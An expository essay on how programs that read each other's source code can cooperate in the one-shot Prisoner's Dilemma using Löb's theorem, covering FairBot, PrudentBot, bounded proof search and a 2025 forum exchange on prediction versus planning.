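# Cooperation by Löb's theorem: prediction, decision and common knowledge

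## The question and the tools it needs

The Löbian handshake is a way for two computer programs to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which the standard advice to each player is to defect. Each program reads the other's code and cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, explains why these proofs exist even though the reasoning sounds circular.

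In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives player A's payoff first and player B's second.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game is "one-shot" when the players meet only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later. A then gets one unit more by defecting, whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. B can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

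An old argument favours cooperation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces it to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s and quotes a later statement of it by Howard. Suppose both players are completely rational, each knows that the other is, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. Then, like two good students working the same sum, they must reach the same answer, so B will decide whatever A decides. The only possible outcomes are 2 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect, so A should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter called this way of thinking "superrationality" and held that the players need only know that their minds are similar.

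Barasz and colleagues describe that last claim as controversial, to say the least. A defender of defection can grant that the two choices will match and still insist that A's choice does not cause B's. Whatever B does, A gains a unit by defecting. The argument also depends heavily on how alike the players are, since two people who are merely similar may reason differently.

### Programs that read each other

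In the 1980s the game theorist Ken Binmore considered a version of the problem that involves much less guesswork. He modelled the players as Turing machines, the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer program, and let them exchange their Gödel numbers before play. A Gödel number is a whole number that encodes a text, so each machine in effect receives the other's source code. Games of this kind are called program games. Each player submits a program, which reads the other player's program before acting. Binmore himself still regarded cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational.

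The payoffs stay the same in a program game, but the argument for defecting no longer works. That argument compares A's two actions while holding B's action constant. When B's program reads A's program, B's action can depend on it, so whoever chooses A's program can't assume that changing A's action will leave B's unchanged.

Howard and McAfee each gave an example. Their program cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. (It has to contain a description of its own text, which programmers can arrange by quining.) Suppose B submits CliqueBot. If A submits CliqueBot too, both cooperate and A gets 2. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets 1 at best. So A has no reason to change, and neither does B. Game theorists call such a pair of choices a Nash equilibrium, and Moshe Tennenholtz called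 an equilibrium between submitted programs a "program equilibrium". Cooperation is not guaranteed, because it is also an equilibrium for both players to submit DefectBot, the program that always defects. No program gets more than 1 against DefectBot, so neither player can do better by switching.

CliqueBot also never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call any program with this property *unexploitable*. Its weakness is that it recognises only exact copies of itself. Two CliqueBots whose programmers used different numbering schemes to encode programs would defect against each other, even though the difference is irrelevant to the game. A programmer could add a list of approved programs, but would then have to do all the reasoning in advance, and the program could not judge an opponent missing from the list.

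An obvious improvement is to run the opponent's code. This works against CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects. But if two programs both try it, A simulates B simulating A, and so on forever, so neither ever chooses an action. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge instead looked for fixed points, which are pairs of actions where each is the program's response to the other. Barasz and colleagues object that many interesting cases have several fixed points and others have none, so the method doesn't determine what a program should do.

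They propose instead that the program try to prove facts about its opponent's code and act on what it proves. A proof can establish how a computation ends without going through all its steps. Working out what such a program can and cannot prove takes a little logic.

### What a theory can prove about programs

Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is the standard formal theory of the whole numbers. Its axioms cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication, and proof by induction. Numbers can encode the text of a program, so a claim about what the program does can be translated into a claim about numbers. Let *a* be the sentence "program A cooperates with B" and *b* the sentence "program B cooperates with A". Both can be translated into arithmetic, and PA may or may not prove them.

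Barasz and colleagues represent each program by a formula of arithmetic. The player cooperates if the formula is true and defects if it is false. They do this for convenience, because proofs about programs that refer to one another require careful tracking of proof lengths. They say that, with suitable settings, their theorems also hold for programs that search for proofs only up to some limit.

Proofs are texts too, so PA can express claims about them. The sentence □*x* is the arithmetical translation of "there is a proof of *x* in PA", which is different from *x* itself. If *x* is "B cooperates with A", then □*x* is the claim that a certain string of symbols exists, not a claim about what B does when the game is played. The symbol ◇*x* abbreviates "there is no proof of not-*x* in PA".

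Two rules govern □ in nearly everything that follows.

*Necessitation* is the rule that if PA proves *x*, then PA also proves □*x*, the statement that PA proves *x*. It holds because a proof is a finite object, checking it is a mechanical calculation, and PA can reproduce any finished calculation. The rule requires a proof of *x*. The truth of *x* is not enough, because some true sentences have no proof in PA.

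*Distribution* is the rule that □(*x* → *y*) gives □*x* → □*y*. Combining a proof that *x* implies *y* with a proof of *x* gives a proof of *y*.

Suppose someone writes program B so that PA proves *a* → *b*, meaning that if A cooperates with B, then B cooperates with A. Necessitation gives □(*a* → *b*), and distribution turns this into □*a* → □*b*. PA therefore proves that if A's cooperation is provable, B's is too, but it has not proved that either program cooperates.

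A theory is *consistent* if it does not prove a contradiction. The symbol ⊥ stands for a fixed contradiction, such as 0 = 1, so the sentence "not □⊥" expresses the consistency of PA. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that if PA is consistent, it cannot prove this sentence. The theory PA+1 is PA with this sentence added as an axiom. Likewise, PA+2 is PA+1 with the consistency of PA+1 added as an axiom, and so on.

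This has a surprising effect on what one can prove about even the simplest program. Let *d* be the sentence "DefectBot cooperates with A". PA proves not-*d* straight from DefectBot's code. Yet PA does not prove that *there is no proof* of *d*. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, *d* included, so to show that *d* has no proof is to show that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do. PA+1 can, as follows:

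1. PA proves not-*d*, so by necessitation □(not-*d*).
2. Not-*d* amounts to *d* → ⊥, so distribution gives □*d* → □⊥.
3. The extra axiom of PA+1 is "not □⊥".
4. Therefore not □*d*: there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates.

Barasz and colleagues call this difference between PA and PA+1 essential. It matters whenever one program tries to predict another that acts on proofs. Exhibiting a proof is enough to show that the other program will find it, but showing that its search will fail requires ruling out every possible proof, and that depends on assuming consistency.

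*Soundness* is a stronger property than consistency. A theory of arithmetic is sound if everything it proves is true of the whole numbers. Adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA gives a theory that is consistent if PA is (otherwise PA could prove its own consistency), but not sound. Soundness matters for programs that act on proofs. FairBot, for example, cooperates if and only if it finds a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates with it. It is unexploitable if PA is sound. Without that assumption, it might find such a proof and cooperate with an opponent that defects.

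PA can't prove its own soundness, in the sense of proving □*x* → *x* for every sentence *x*. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □*x* → *x* only for sentences *x* that it already proves.

The last term, common knowledge, comes from the theory of knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives the example of students who each know that the instructor will be late, but who may each think that nobody else knows. Once a student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge. Howard's argument for cooperation relies on an assumption of this sort about the players' rationality.

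### The exchange of December 2025

On 7 December 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Robust Cooperation* with five others, posted the essay *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* on the forum LessWrong. The essay is about how he stays sane while expecting the end of the world, but one of his methods raises a general issue about prediction and planning.

Yudkowsky describes a trick for getting out of bed. He finds the part of his mind that holds his plan for his next movement, puts an image there of himself getting up, and lets the image turn into action. The image feels like a prediction, but he maintains that it is a plan, because its function is to control what he does. Changing it is therefore different, he argues, from talking himself into a convenient belief. He thinks questions of fact must be kept entirely separate from the consequences of believing one answer or another. He is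 scornful of people who meditate on Löb's theorem until they are convinced that whatever they believe will come true, though he allows that this may work for some of them, since the belief can overwrite the plan.

He also rejects active inference, a family of theories in neuroscience on which the brain acts by predicting its own movements and then making the predictions come true. He thinks it is an accident of biology that human brains reuse predictive machinery for control. His counterexample is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, which kept prediction and planning apart and "worked just fine". In the discussion below the essay he put the view more strongly: "Prediction and planning remain incredibly distinct as structures of cognitive work". He compared equations that add the two together to a town sign that adds up the town's elevation, population and year of founding.

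One commenter, apparently Anna Salamon, disagreed in part. (Another participant refers to the commenter's post about "believing in", and Salamon had posted an essay called *Believing In* in February 2024.) She accepts Yudkowsky's claim for a single agent with perhaps three hypotheses and a handful of possible actions, but she has difficulty with choices like which blog post to write, where there are far too many options to consider one at a time. A writer has to think about parts of the post, such as whether to include idea X, open with a certain joke, or aim at readers like Alice. To judge whether to aim the post at Alice, the writer needs to *predict* whether it will contain idea X. But when the writer turns to idea X itself, whether to include it is something to *decide*. Salamon reports that her own thinking switches back and forth between predicting and deciding about the same part.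 She doesn't know what a good structure for such planning would be, but she suspects that minds quite unlike ours would need the switching too.

This is a fair challenge to the Deep Blue example, but it does not refute Yudkowsky. An agent may use one question in two roles and still keep track of which role the question is playing. Salamon's own description assumes that the two attitudes can be told apart.

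In Salamon's example, an agent's decisions depend on predictions about its other decisions, which forms a loop. Another commenter, apparently Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, goes further and suggests that this may be unavoidable for any intelligence, because the cleverer an agent is, the harder its own behaviour is to predict. His example is a programmer who could build an ambitious or a modest version of some software. The ambitious version requires reworking the basic design at once, so what to do today depends on which version the programmer will end up building, which in turn depends partly on what today's work reveals.

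He then adds common knowledge as another hard case. He thinks people make some kind of leap of faith and act as though they had it, and he asks how this is supposed to work, even in theory, for agents of comparable complexity. He brings up the handshake here, which as far as he can tell doesn't "especially look like it has predictions / decisions separated out".

That is a single hedged sentence in a forum comment. Benson-Tilsen does not say which program he has in mind or what would count as separating the two, and he offers no argument. But the remark is worth working out, because the handshake is a much harder case for Yudkowsky's view than getting out of bed. The untidiness of the human brain can't explain the handshake's structure, because every step is explicit. Yet each program acts on a conclusion about the other, and whether that conclusion is true depends on the program's own action.

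Philosophers also write about this contrast, usually as one between theoretical and practical reasoning. In the draft paper *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) observes that most of this literature concerns unhappy cases, such as Professor Procrastinate, who predicts that he won't write a review he has strong reason to write. She proposes to look at the happy cases, where people predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do. Two programs that each prove they will both cooperate, and then do so, look more like a happy case, if the comparison holds at all.

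Benson-Tilsen's remark combines two questions that need separate answers. A program's *prediction* is its conclusion about what will happen, and its *decision* is the step that settles what it does itself. The first question is whether, inside each program in the handshake, these are two separate things or one thing under two descriptions. The second is whether the programs' cooperation, which they reach by exchanging only their source code, explains how two agents could come to have common knowledge, or whether they have it from the start because of the set-up.

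## How two programs cooperate by proving that they will

The handshake began as a way to fix CliqueBot, a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. CliqueBot is safe, but almost any difference in the other program's source code stops it cooperating. Even an added comment is enough, according to Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Modal combat*, though comments don't affect what a program does. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that the two men who published the CliqueBot idea wrote it differently, Howard in BASIC and McAfee as a formula of recursion theory. Their programs would therefore defect against each other.

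A looser test of the text can be too permissive. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan recalled a tournament for programs that read each other's code. Many entrants cooperated if they found a particular string in the opponent's code that meant "I will cooperate with you". Filan admitted that this doesn't quite make sense if you think hard about it, presumably because a program that defects can also contain the string. He still thought such tricks could be better than nothing for a program that can't do much computation on its opponent's code.

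### FairBot and the missing first step

FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it, however the opponent's code is written. Like CliqueBot, it has to contain a description of its own text, because the proof is about how the opponent treats FairBot in particular. Barasz and colleagues trace the program to a 2010 LessWrong post by a user called cousin_it, and they credit Vladimir Slepnev with first showing that it cooperates with itself. LaVictoire and colleagues use an idealised version that consults an oracle instead of searching for a proof. The oracle is an imaginary device that always reports correctly whether a sentence has a proof.

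FairBot's moves against two opponents are easy to work out. CooperateBot's cooperation follows directly from its code, so FairBot finds a proof of it and cooperates, and both players get 2. DefectBot defects, so if PA is sound, there is no proof that it cooperates. FairBot then defects too, and both get 1.

The hard case is when FairBot faces another FairBot. Suppose different people wrote A and B, perhaps in different programming languages, but both programs follow FairBot's rule. A needs a proof of *b*, the sentence "B cooperates with A". B cooperates only if it finds a proof of *a*, so the obvious way to prove *b* is to show that *a* has a proof by producing one. But A cooperates only if it finds a proof of *b*, so each proof seems to need the other one first.

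FairBot only has to establish whether there is a proof that its opponent cooperates, so it doesn't face quite the same regress that defeats simulation. The worry is that no such proof exists, in which case both programs would defect. Judging by the rule alone, that outcome looks as stable as mutual cooperation. In either case, the programs follow the rule, cooperating if they find a proof and defecting if they don't. Barasz and colleagues say that both outcomes seem philosophically consistent, but Löb's theorem shows that the programs cooperate.

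### Löb's theorem, line by line

Löb's theorem states that if PA proves □*x* → *x*, then PA proves *x*. So to prove *x* in PA, it is enough to assume that a proof of *x* exists and derive *x* from that assumption.

Löb's theorem began as the answer to a question about self-reference. Gödel had studied a sentence that asserts its own unprovability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, Leon Henkin asked about a sentence *h* that asserts its own provability, so that PA proves *h* ↔ □*h* (the arrow ↔ means "if and only if"). Such a sentence is true if it has a proof and false if it has none, and it isn't obvious which is the case. Löb took up the question three years later. Since PA proves □*h* → *h*, his theorem implies that PA proves *h*. When FairBot plays an exact copy of itself, the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" is a Henkin sentence.

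The proof needs four properties of □, which Bailitis sets out in a memo on the theorem. Two are necessitation (from a proof of *y*, get a proof of □*y*) and distribution (from □(*y* → *z*), get □*y* → □*z*). The third is *internal necessitation*, which means that PA proves □*y* → □□*y* for every sentence *y*. Necessitation applies only when someone has a proof of *y*. Internal necessitation is the corresponding statement inside PA, that *if* *y* has a proof, then there is also a proof that it has one.

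The fourth property is that PA can build self-referring sentences of a certain kind. For any *x* there is a sentence *s* such that PA proves

*s* ↔ (□*s* → *x*).

In words, *s* amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then *x*". Logicians construct it with the diagonal lemma, which lets a sentence refer to itself, much as quining lets a program refer to its own source code.

Now suppose that PA proves □*x* → *x*. The following lines are all theorems of PA.

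1. *s* → (□*s* → *x*). This is one half of the definition of *s*.
2. □*s* → □(□*s* → *x*), by necessitation and distribution from line 1.
3. □*s* → (□□*s* → □*x*), by distributing the □ on the right of line 2.
4. □*s* → □□*s*, by internal necessitation.
5. □*s* → □*x*, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □*s* → *x*, from line 5 and the supposition that PA proves □*x* → *x*.
7. *s*, because line 6 is exactly what *s* amounts to.
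8. □*s*, by necessitation from line 7.
9. *x*, from lines 6 and 8.

Line 5 shows that a proof of *s* would yield a proof of *x*. This holds for any *x*, even a false one. Only line 6 uses the supposition, which lets us replace "a proof of *x*" with *x* itself. Because *s* refers to its own provability, line 6 is equivalent to *s*, so PA has now proved *s*. That proof satisfies the condition in line 6, so *x* follows.

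The argument resembles an old puzzle about the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", from which ordinary reasoning seems to prove that Santa Claus exists. Replacing truth with provability removes the paradox, because the argument stops at line 5 unless PA can prove □*x* → *x* for the *x* in question. It is not enough for □*x* → *x* to be true, because line 8 applies necessitation to line 7, so everything that leads to line 7 must be a theorem.

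### Two FairBots

For two FairBots, PA can prove *a* ↔ □*b* and *b* ↔ □*a* from their code. Barasz and colleagues use these two facts to prove that both cooperate, as follows.

1. □*b* → *a*, and □*a* → *b*. Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. (□*a* and □*b*) → (*a* and *b*), from line 1.
3. □(*a* and *b*) → (□*a* and □*b*), since a proof that both cooperate yields a proof for each.
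4. □(*a* and *b*) → (*a* and *b*), from lines 2 and 3.
5. *a* and *b*, by Löb's theorem, with "*a* and *b*" in the place of *x*.

The important step is line 4, which states that if there were a proof of mutual cooperation, there would be mutual cooperation. PA proves this without assuming that either program cooperates. Line 5 then gives an actual proof of mutual cooperation. This proof is finite, and anyone could write it out in full by inserting the nine lines of Löb's argument. A can extract a proof of *b* from it, so A's search succeeds and A cooperates. B likewise gets a proof of *a*. The proof of *b* does not start from an already found proof of *a*, so the missing first step is not needed.

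The derivation uses only the two facts about how the programs behave, not their texts. FairBots can therefore cooperate even if they differ in comments, programming language or numbering scheme, while CliqueBots with the same differences would not.

The argument for mutual cooperation also uses only half of FairBot's rule, that FairBot cooperates *if* there is a proof that its opponent will cooperate. The other half, that it cooperates *only if* there is such a proof, makes FairBot unexploitable when PA is sound.

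When Barasz and colleagues announced the result on LessWrong, they made only the weaker assumption that PA is consistent. The FairBot in that announcement searches only for proofs up to a certain length, and consistency is enough for real programs that halt. If the opponent halts and defects, its run is a finite calculation, so PA proves that it defects. A consistent PA can't then also prove that it cooperates. The stronger assumption is necessary for the idealised players that are formulas of arithmetic, because we can't always determine what they do by running them.

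The same argument fails at line 1 for defection, so the two outcomes are not tied, even though they appear to be. Line 1 would require PA to prove that if there is a proof of mutual defection, both programs defect. But a FairBot defects when there is *no* proof that its opponent cooperates, not when there is a proof that its opponent defects. To get from "there is a proof that B defects" to "there is no proof that B cooperates", PA would have to rule out having proofs of both. That means proving its own consistency, which PA can't do if it is consistent.

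### Working out a match level by level

For a large class of programs, which Barasz and colleagues call *modal agents*, we can use a short calculation instead of finding a proof like this for every new pair. A modal agent's action depends only on whether certain sentences are provable, and those sentences may concern only what the opponent does against the agent itself and against other, simpler modal agents. FairBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot are modal agents. CliqueBot is not, because it treats two opponents differently even when PA proves that they always act alike.

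You can work out a match by writing down the definition of each action, such as *a* ↔ □*b*, and finding the truth values one level at a time, starting from level 0.

- At level 0, every sentence that begins with □ is true.
- At level *n*, □*x* is true if *x* was true at every lower level, and false otherwise.
- "And", "or" and "not" work as usual, and the definitions then give each program's action at that level.

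(The rule for level 0 is a case of the rule for level *n*, since level 0 has no lower levels at which *x* could fail.) The values eventually stop changing, and the final values are what the programs do.

Two FairBots are quick. At level 0, □*a* and □*b* are true, so *a* and *b* are true. At level 1, *a* and *b* have been true so far, so □*a* and □*b* are true again, and so on for ever. Both programs cooperate. FairBot against DefectBot takes one more step, because *b* is false at every level:

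| Level | *b* | □*b* | *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | true | true |
| 1 | false | false | false |
| 2 | false | false | false |

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0 and defects from then on, so it defects.

The odd result at level 0 arises because that level describes an imaginary situation in which PA is inconsistent and therefore proves everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. At level 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not. At level 2, PA+1 is consistent but PA+2 is not, and so on. On the usual assumption that PA is sound, all these theories are consistent, so no single level describes the real situation. The real outcome is the value that holds from some level onwards. The low levels still matter because PA can't rule them out. The "true" in the top row is why PA does not prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot.

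The calculation soon settles. A sentence □*x* can change only once, from true to false, because if *x* fails at some level, every higher level has that failure below it. If none of the □ sentences changes from one level to the next, none will ever change again. According to Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic*, a definition with a single □ settles by level 1. In general, the number of □ sentences involved limits how many levels are needed.

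The □ sentences matter as well as the final action. TrollBot, a modal agent invented by Barasz and colleagues, cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with *DefectBot*. Arbital leaves it as an exercise whether TrollBot cooperates with itself. Let *u* be "TrollBot cooperates with DefectBot" and *t* be "TrollBot cooperates with TrollBot". DefectBot does not cooperate with itself, so *u* ↔ □⊥. TrollBot cooperates with itself if and only if PA proves *u*, so *t* ↔ □*u*.

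| Level | *u* (same as □⊥) | *t* (same as □*u*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true |
| 1 | false | true |
| 2 | false | false |
| 3 | false | false |

Someone who looked only at *t* would see "true" twice and stop too early. TrollBot defects against itself.

### Why the calculation gives the right answer

The calculation works because of the fixed point theorem of GL, or Gödel–Löb logic, a modal logic that captures what PA can prove about its own provability. A *fixed point* is a sentence that satisfies a definition referring to itself. Boolos (2010), in *The fixed point theorem*, credits the theorem to Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin, who found it independently, and calls it the most striking application of modal logic to the study of provability.

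The theorem's one condition is that every mention of the sentence being defined must lie inside a □. Boolos calls such a definition "modalized". The condition explains why van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge ran into trouble when they looked for fixed points between programs. If each program copies the other's action, so that *a* ↔ *b* and *b* ↔ *a*, there are two solutions, both cooperating and both defecting. If A copies B while B does the opposite of A, there is no solution. If each program instead acts on a *proof* of what the other does, the definitions become *a* ↔ □*b* and *b* ↔ □*a* in the first case, and *a* ↔ □*b* and *b* ↔ □(not-*a*) in the second. Each case then has exactly one solution, because under the level rules the value of □*b* at any level depends only on lower levels. The values can therefore be calculated in order, with only one possible value at each step.

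Three more steps lead from the theorem to what the programs do:

1. The solution for a match no longer mentions *a* or *b*, so it contains only ⊥, □ and the usual connectives. Boolos (2010), in *On GL*, proves that every such sentence is equivalent to a combination of ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on. For FairBot against DefectBot the solution is simply □⊥.
2. Whatever GL proves holds in PA when arithmetical sentences replace the letters. Barasz and colleagues use this to show that PA itself proves each program's action equivalent to the solution. The programs can't do anything else, because PA also proves that any two solutions agree.
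3. If PA is sound, the sentences □⊥, □□⊥ and so on are all false. Replacing them with "false" gives the real outcome, which is also the value that the levels settle on.

Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, two of the paper's authors, wrote a computer program that works out such matches automatically. The group says it found its favourite program, PrudentBot, only after it had this tool.

### A program that defects on proof

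In the discussion of December 2025, one participant compared FairBot with its reverse, a program that defects if and only if it proves that its opponent defects against it. We can call this program the default cooperator, since it cooperates whenever its search for a proof fails. In everyday language, both programs do to others what they expect others to do to them, and the default cooperator sounds friendlier.

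It defects against itself. The two definitions are not-*a* ↔ □(not-*b*) and not-*b* ↔ □(not-*a*), which are FairBot's definitions with "defects" in place of "cooperates". The five-line derivation works with the same substitution. A proof of mutual defection would bring about mutual defection, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. Both programs find it and defect, so each gets 1, although each would have cooperated if it had found no proof.

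The participant also recalled that FairBot beats this program when the two play each other. If A is FairBot and B is the default cooperator, then *a* ↔ □*b*, and not-*b* ↔ □(not-*a*).

| Level | □*b* | *a* | □(not-*a*) | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | false |
| 1 | false | false | false | true |
| 2 | false | false | false | true |

At level 0 both searches succeed, so FairBot cooperates and the default cooperator defects. At level 1, □*b* is false because *b* was false at level 0, and □(not-*a*) is false because *a* was true at level 0, so both searches fail. Both □ sentences stay false at every higher level, so *a* stays false and *b* stays true. FairBot defects and gets 3, and the default cooperator gets 0.

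The reason is the same limit on PA that prevented two FairBots from proving that they would defect. FairBot can prove that B cooperates only by proving that B's search fails, and B can prove that FairBot defects only by proving that FairBot's search fails. Either proof would amount to a proof in PA that PA is consistent, so neither exists. Both searches therefore fail, and each program takes its default action.

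So whether the handshake succeeds depends on which action each program takes when it finds a proof. By Löb's theorem, two programs will both take an action if each takes it on finding a proof that the other will. This holds for defection as well as cooperation, so two programs that cooperate unless they find a proof that the other will defect would both defect, which is the worse result.

### What FairBot gives away

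FairBot also has a weakness. It cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, when it could safely defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues think this looks like decency only if we treat CooperateBot as a person. In their deliberately silly example, someone with a cold must decide whether to go out and risk infecting friends. The virus also has a "choice", since it could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, and nobody thinks the patient should infect their friends to repay the virus for not mutating. If the patient cared about the virus as much as about the friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

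Barasz and colleagues prove that no modal agent can achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot and still defect against CooperateBot if it considers only how the opponent treats the agent itself. Suppose a program X looks only at what PA can prove about the opponent's action towards X, and suppose PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot finds this proof and cooperates with X. Since PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X as well, X cannot distinguish the two opponents and must cooperate with both. To tell them apart, a program has to check how the opponent treats a third program, as PrudentBot does with DefectBot.

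Even then, no program can do best against every opponent, because for any program X someone could write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. TrollBot is a milder case. It cooperates with CooperateBot because CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, and it defects against FairBot, which defects against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues reply that nobody should expect a TrollBot to arise naturally, and that a program which handles the more natural opponents well may be good enough. They admit they don't know how to make that reasoning precise.

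## Limited time, different proof systems, and simulation in place of proof

A FairBot that looks through all possible proofs can't run on a real computer. If there is no proof that its opponent cooperates, the search never ends, and no program can always tell in advance whether a sentence has a proof, so a usable FairBot has to stop searching at some point. Let FairBot(*k*) be the program that checks every text of up to *k* characters, cooperates if one of them is a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gives Python code for programs of this kind.

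Critch (2016) showed that two copies of FairBot(*k*), A and B, cooperate with each other when *k* is large enough. Mutual defection might seem more likely, because A has to prove that B cooperates, which means proving that B's search succeeds, and the direct way to do that is to follow the search. B checks every text of up to *k* characters, so a record of its search would be vastly longer than *k* characters, and A would give up long before reaching it. B has the same problem with A's search.

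### Löb's theorem with a limit on length

Critch's tool is a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the whole number *k*, and let *f*(*k*) be a limit, in characters, that a program can compute from *k*. Suppose PA proves the following for every *k* at once:

if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*).

Then there is a threshold *k̂* such that PA proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* above *k̂*, provided that *f* grows fast enough. The exact condition is

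*f*(*k*) ≻ *E*(O(lg *k*)).

Here lg *k* is the base-2 logarithm of *k*, roughly the number of binary digits in *k*, and O(lg *k*) stands for any quantity that stays below some fixed multiple of lg *k*. *E* is the "proof expansion function": if a sentence has a proof of *n* characters, then PA can prove in at most *E*(*n*) characters that such a proof exists. The sign ≻ means that the left side eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of lg *k* and stays above it.

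The condition comes from internal necessitation, the step in Löb's argument that goes from a proof of *y* to a proof that *y* has a proof. The second proof is longer than the first, which matters when proof length is limited because the longer proof must also fit within the limit. The proofs in the argument mention *k* a fixed number of times, so their length grows in proportion to lg *k*, and *f*(*k*) must be large enough to fit them after expansion.

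For FairBot(*k*) against itself, *p*(*k*) is "FairBot(*k*) cooperates with FairBot(*k*)" and *f*(*k*) is *k*. PA proves the required implication from the code, since the program cooperates if it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that its copy will cooperate. The growth condition requires *k* to outgrow *E*(*c* lg *k*) for every constant *c*. It does if *E*(*n*) grows no faster than some power of *n*, but it would not if proofs expanded exponentially. So FairBot(*k*) cooperates with itself for every *k* above the threshold.

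The proof can fit within the limit because it doesn't contain a record of either program's search. It is a single general argument with the number *k* filled in. Raising the limit from a billion characters to a trillion gives each program a thousand times as much room but adds only three decimal digits to the proof wherever *k* appears, so the proof fits once the limit is large enough. Critch also has a theorem for programs that differ from each other, and their limits need not be equal as long as both are large enough.

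If *k* is too small for the proof to fit, both programs defect and each gets 1. This is disappointing but safe, because FairBot(*k*) never cooperates with a defector at any value of *k*, provided that everything it proves is true.

The default cooperator, which defects only if it proves that its opponent will, is not safe in this way. Critch and colleagues consider it against DefectBot with two limits on its proof search. With a limit of 10 characters, it can't find even the simple proof that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, which they estimate at about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects. FairBot makes the opposite error when its search is too short, because it can defect against an opponent that would cooperate.

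Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, raised a doubt about an early draft of Critch's paper. PA's axioms are true of the ordinary whole numbers, but also of "non-standard" structures, which contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number. Stevens worried that the threshold *k̂* might be one of these elements, in which case no real program could have a limit above it.

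He accepts that the theorem may be true, and the objection does not seem to apply to it. According to the theorem, PA proves something about every *k* above *k̂*. To put *k̂* into a sentence of PA, someone has to write it as a numeral, and only ordinary numbers have numerals. A more practical worry is that an ordinary number can still be too large for any computer. The theorem later appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, in Critch's *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019).

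### PrudentBot

PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed to exploit CooperateBot as FairBot does not, cooperates with an opponent X if and only if both of these hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

If PA is sound, the PA condition makes PrudentBot unexploitable, as it does FairBot. The PA+1 condition is meant to stop PrudentBot from cooperating with opponents that cooperate with anyone. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PA+1 can't prove that it defects there unless PA+1 is inconsistent. PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot and gets 3.

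FairBot is the reason for using two theories. In the level-by-level calculation, "FairBot cooperates with DefectBot" was equivalent to □⊥, so "FairBot *defects* against DefectBot" is equivalent to the consistency of PA. PA can't prove its own consistency, but PA+1 has it as an axiom.

If PrudentBot used PA for both checks, it would find no proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot, so it would defect against FairBot. It would also defect against its own copy, and both would get 1. This is because a copy of PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates, and PA can't prove that no such proof exists.

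With PA+1, PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate, as follows. Let *a* be "PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot" and *b* be "FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot".

1. PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. This proof is a finite text, so PA can verify that it exists.
2. PA therefore proves that the PA+1 condition holds, which leaves only the PA condition: *a* ↔ □*b*.
3. FairBot's rule gives *b* ↔ □*a*.
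4. These are the same two facts as for a pair of FairBots, so *a* and *b* both follow by Löb's theorem.

The same steps work for two PrudentBots, because PA+1 also proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore gets the same payoff as FairBot when playing FairBot, PrudentBot or DefectBot, and one unit more when playing CooperateBot.

PrudentBot's own behaviour can be harder to predict than FairBot's. "PA+1 proves *y*" means the same as "PA proves that if PA is consistent, then *y*". When the opponent is CooperateBot, *y* is false, so the check reduces to □□⊥. This sentence is true at levels 0 and 1 and false from level 2 onwards. The calculation therefore gives the right answer, but a program would need PA+2 to prove that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot.

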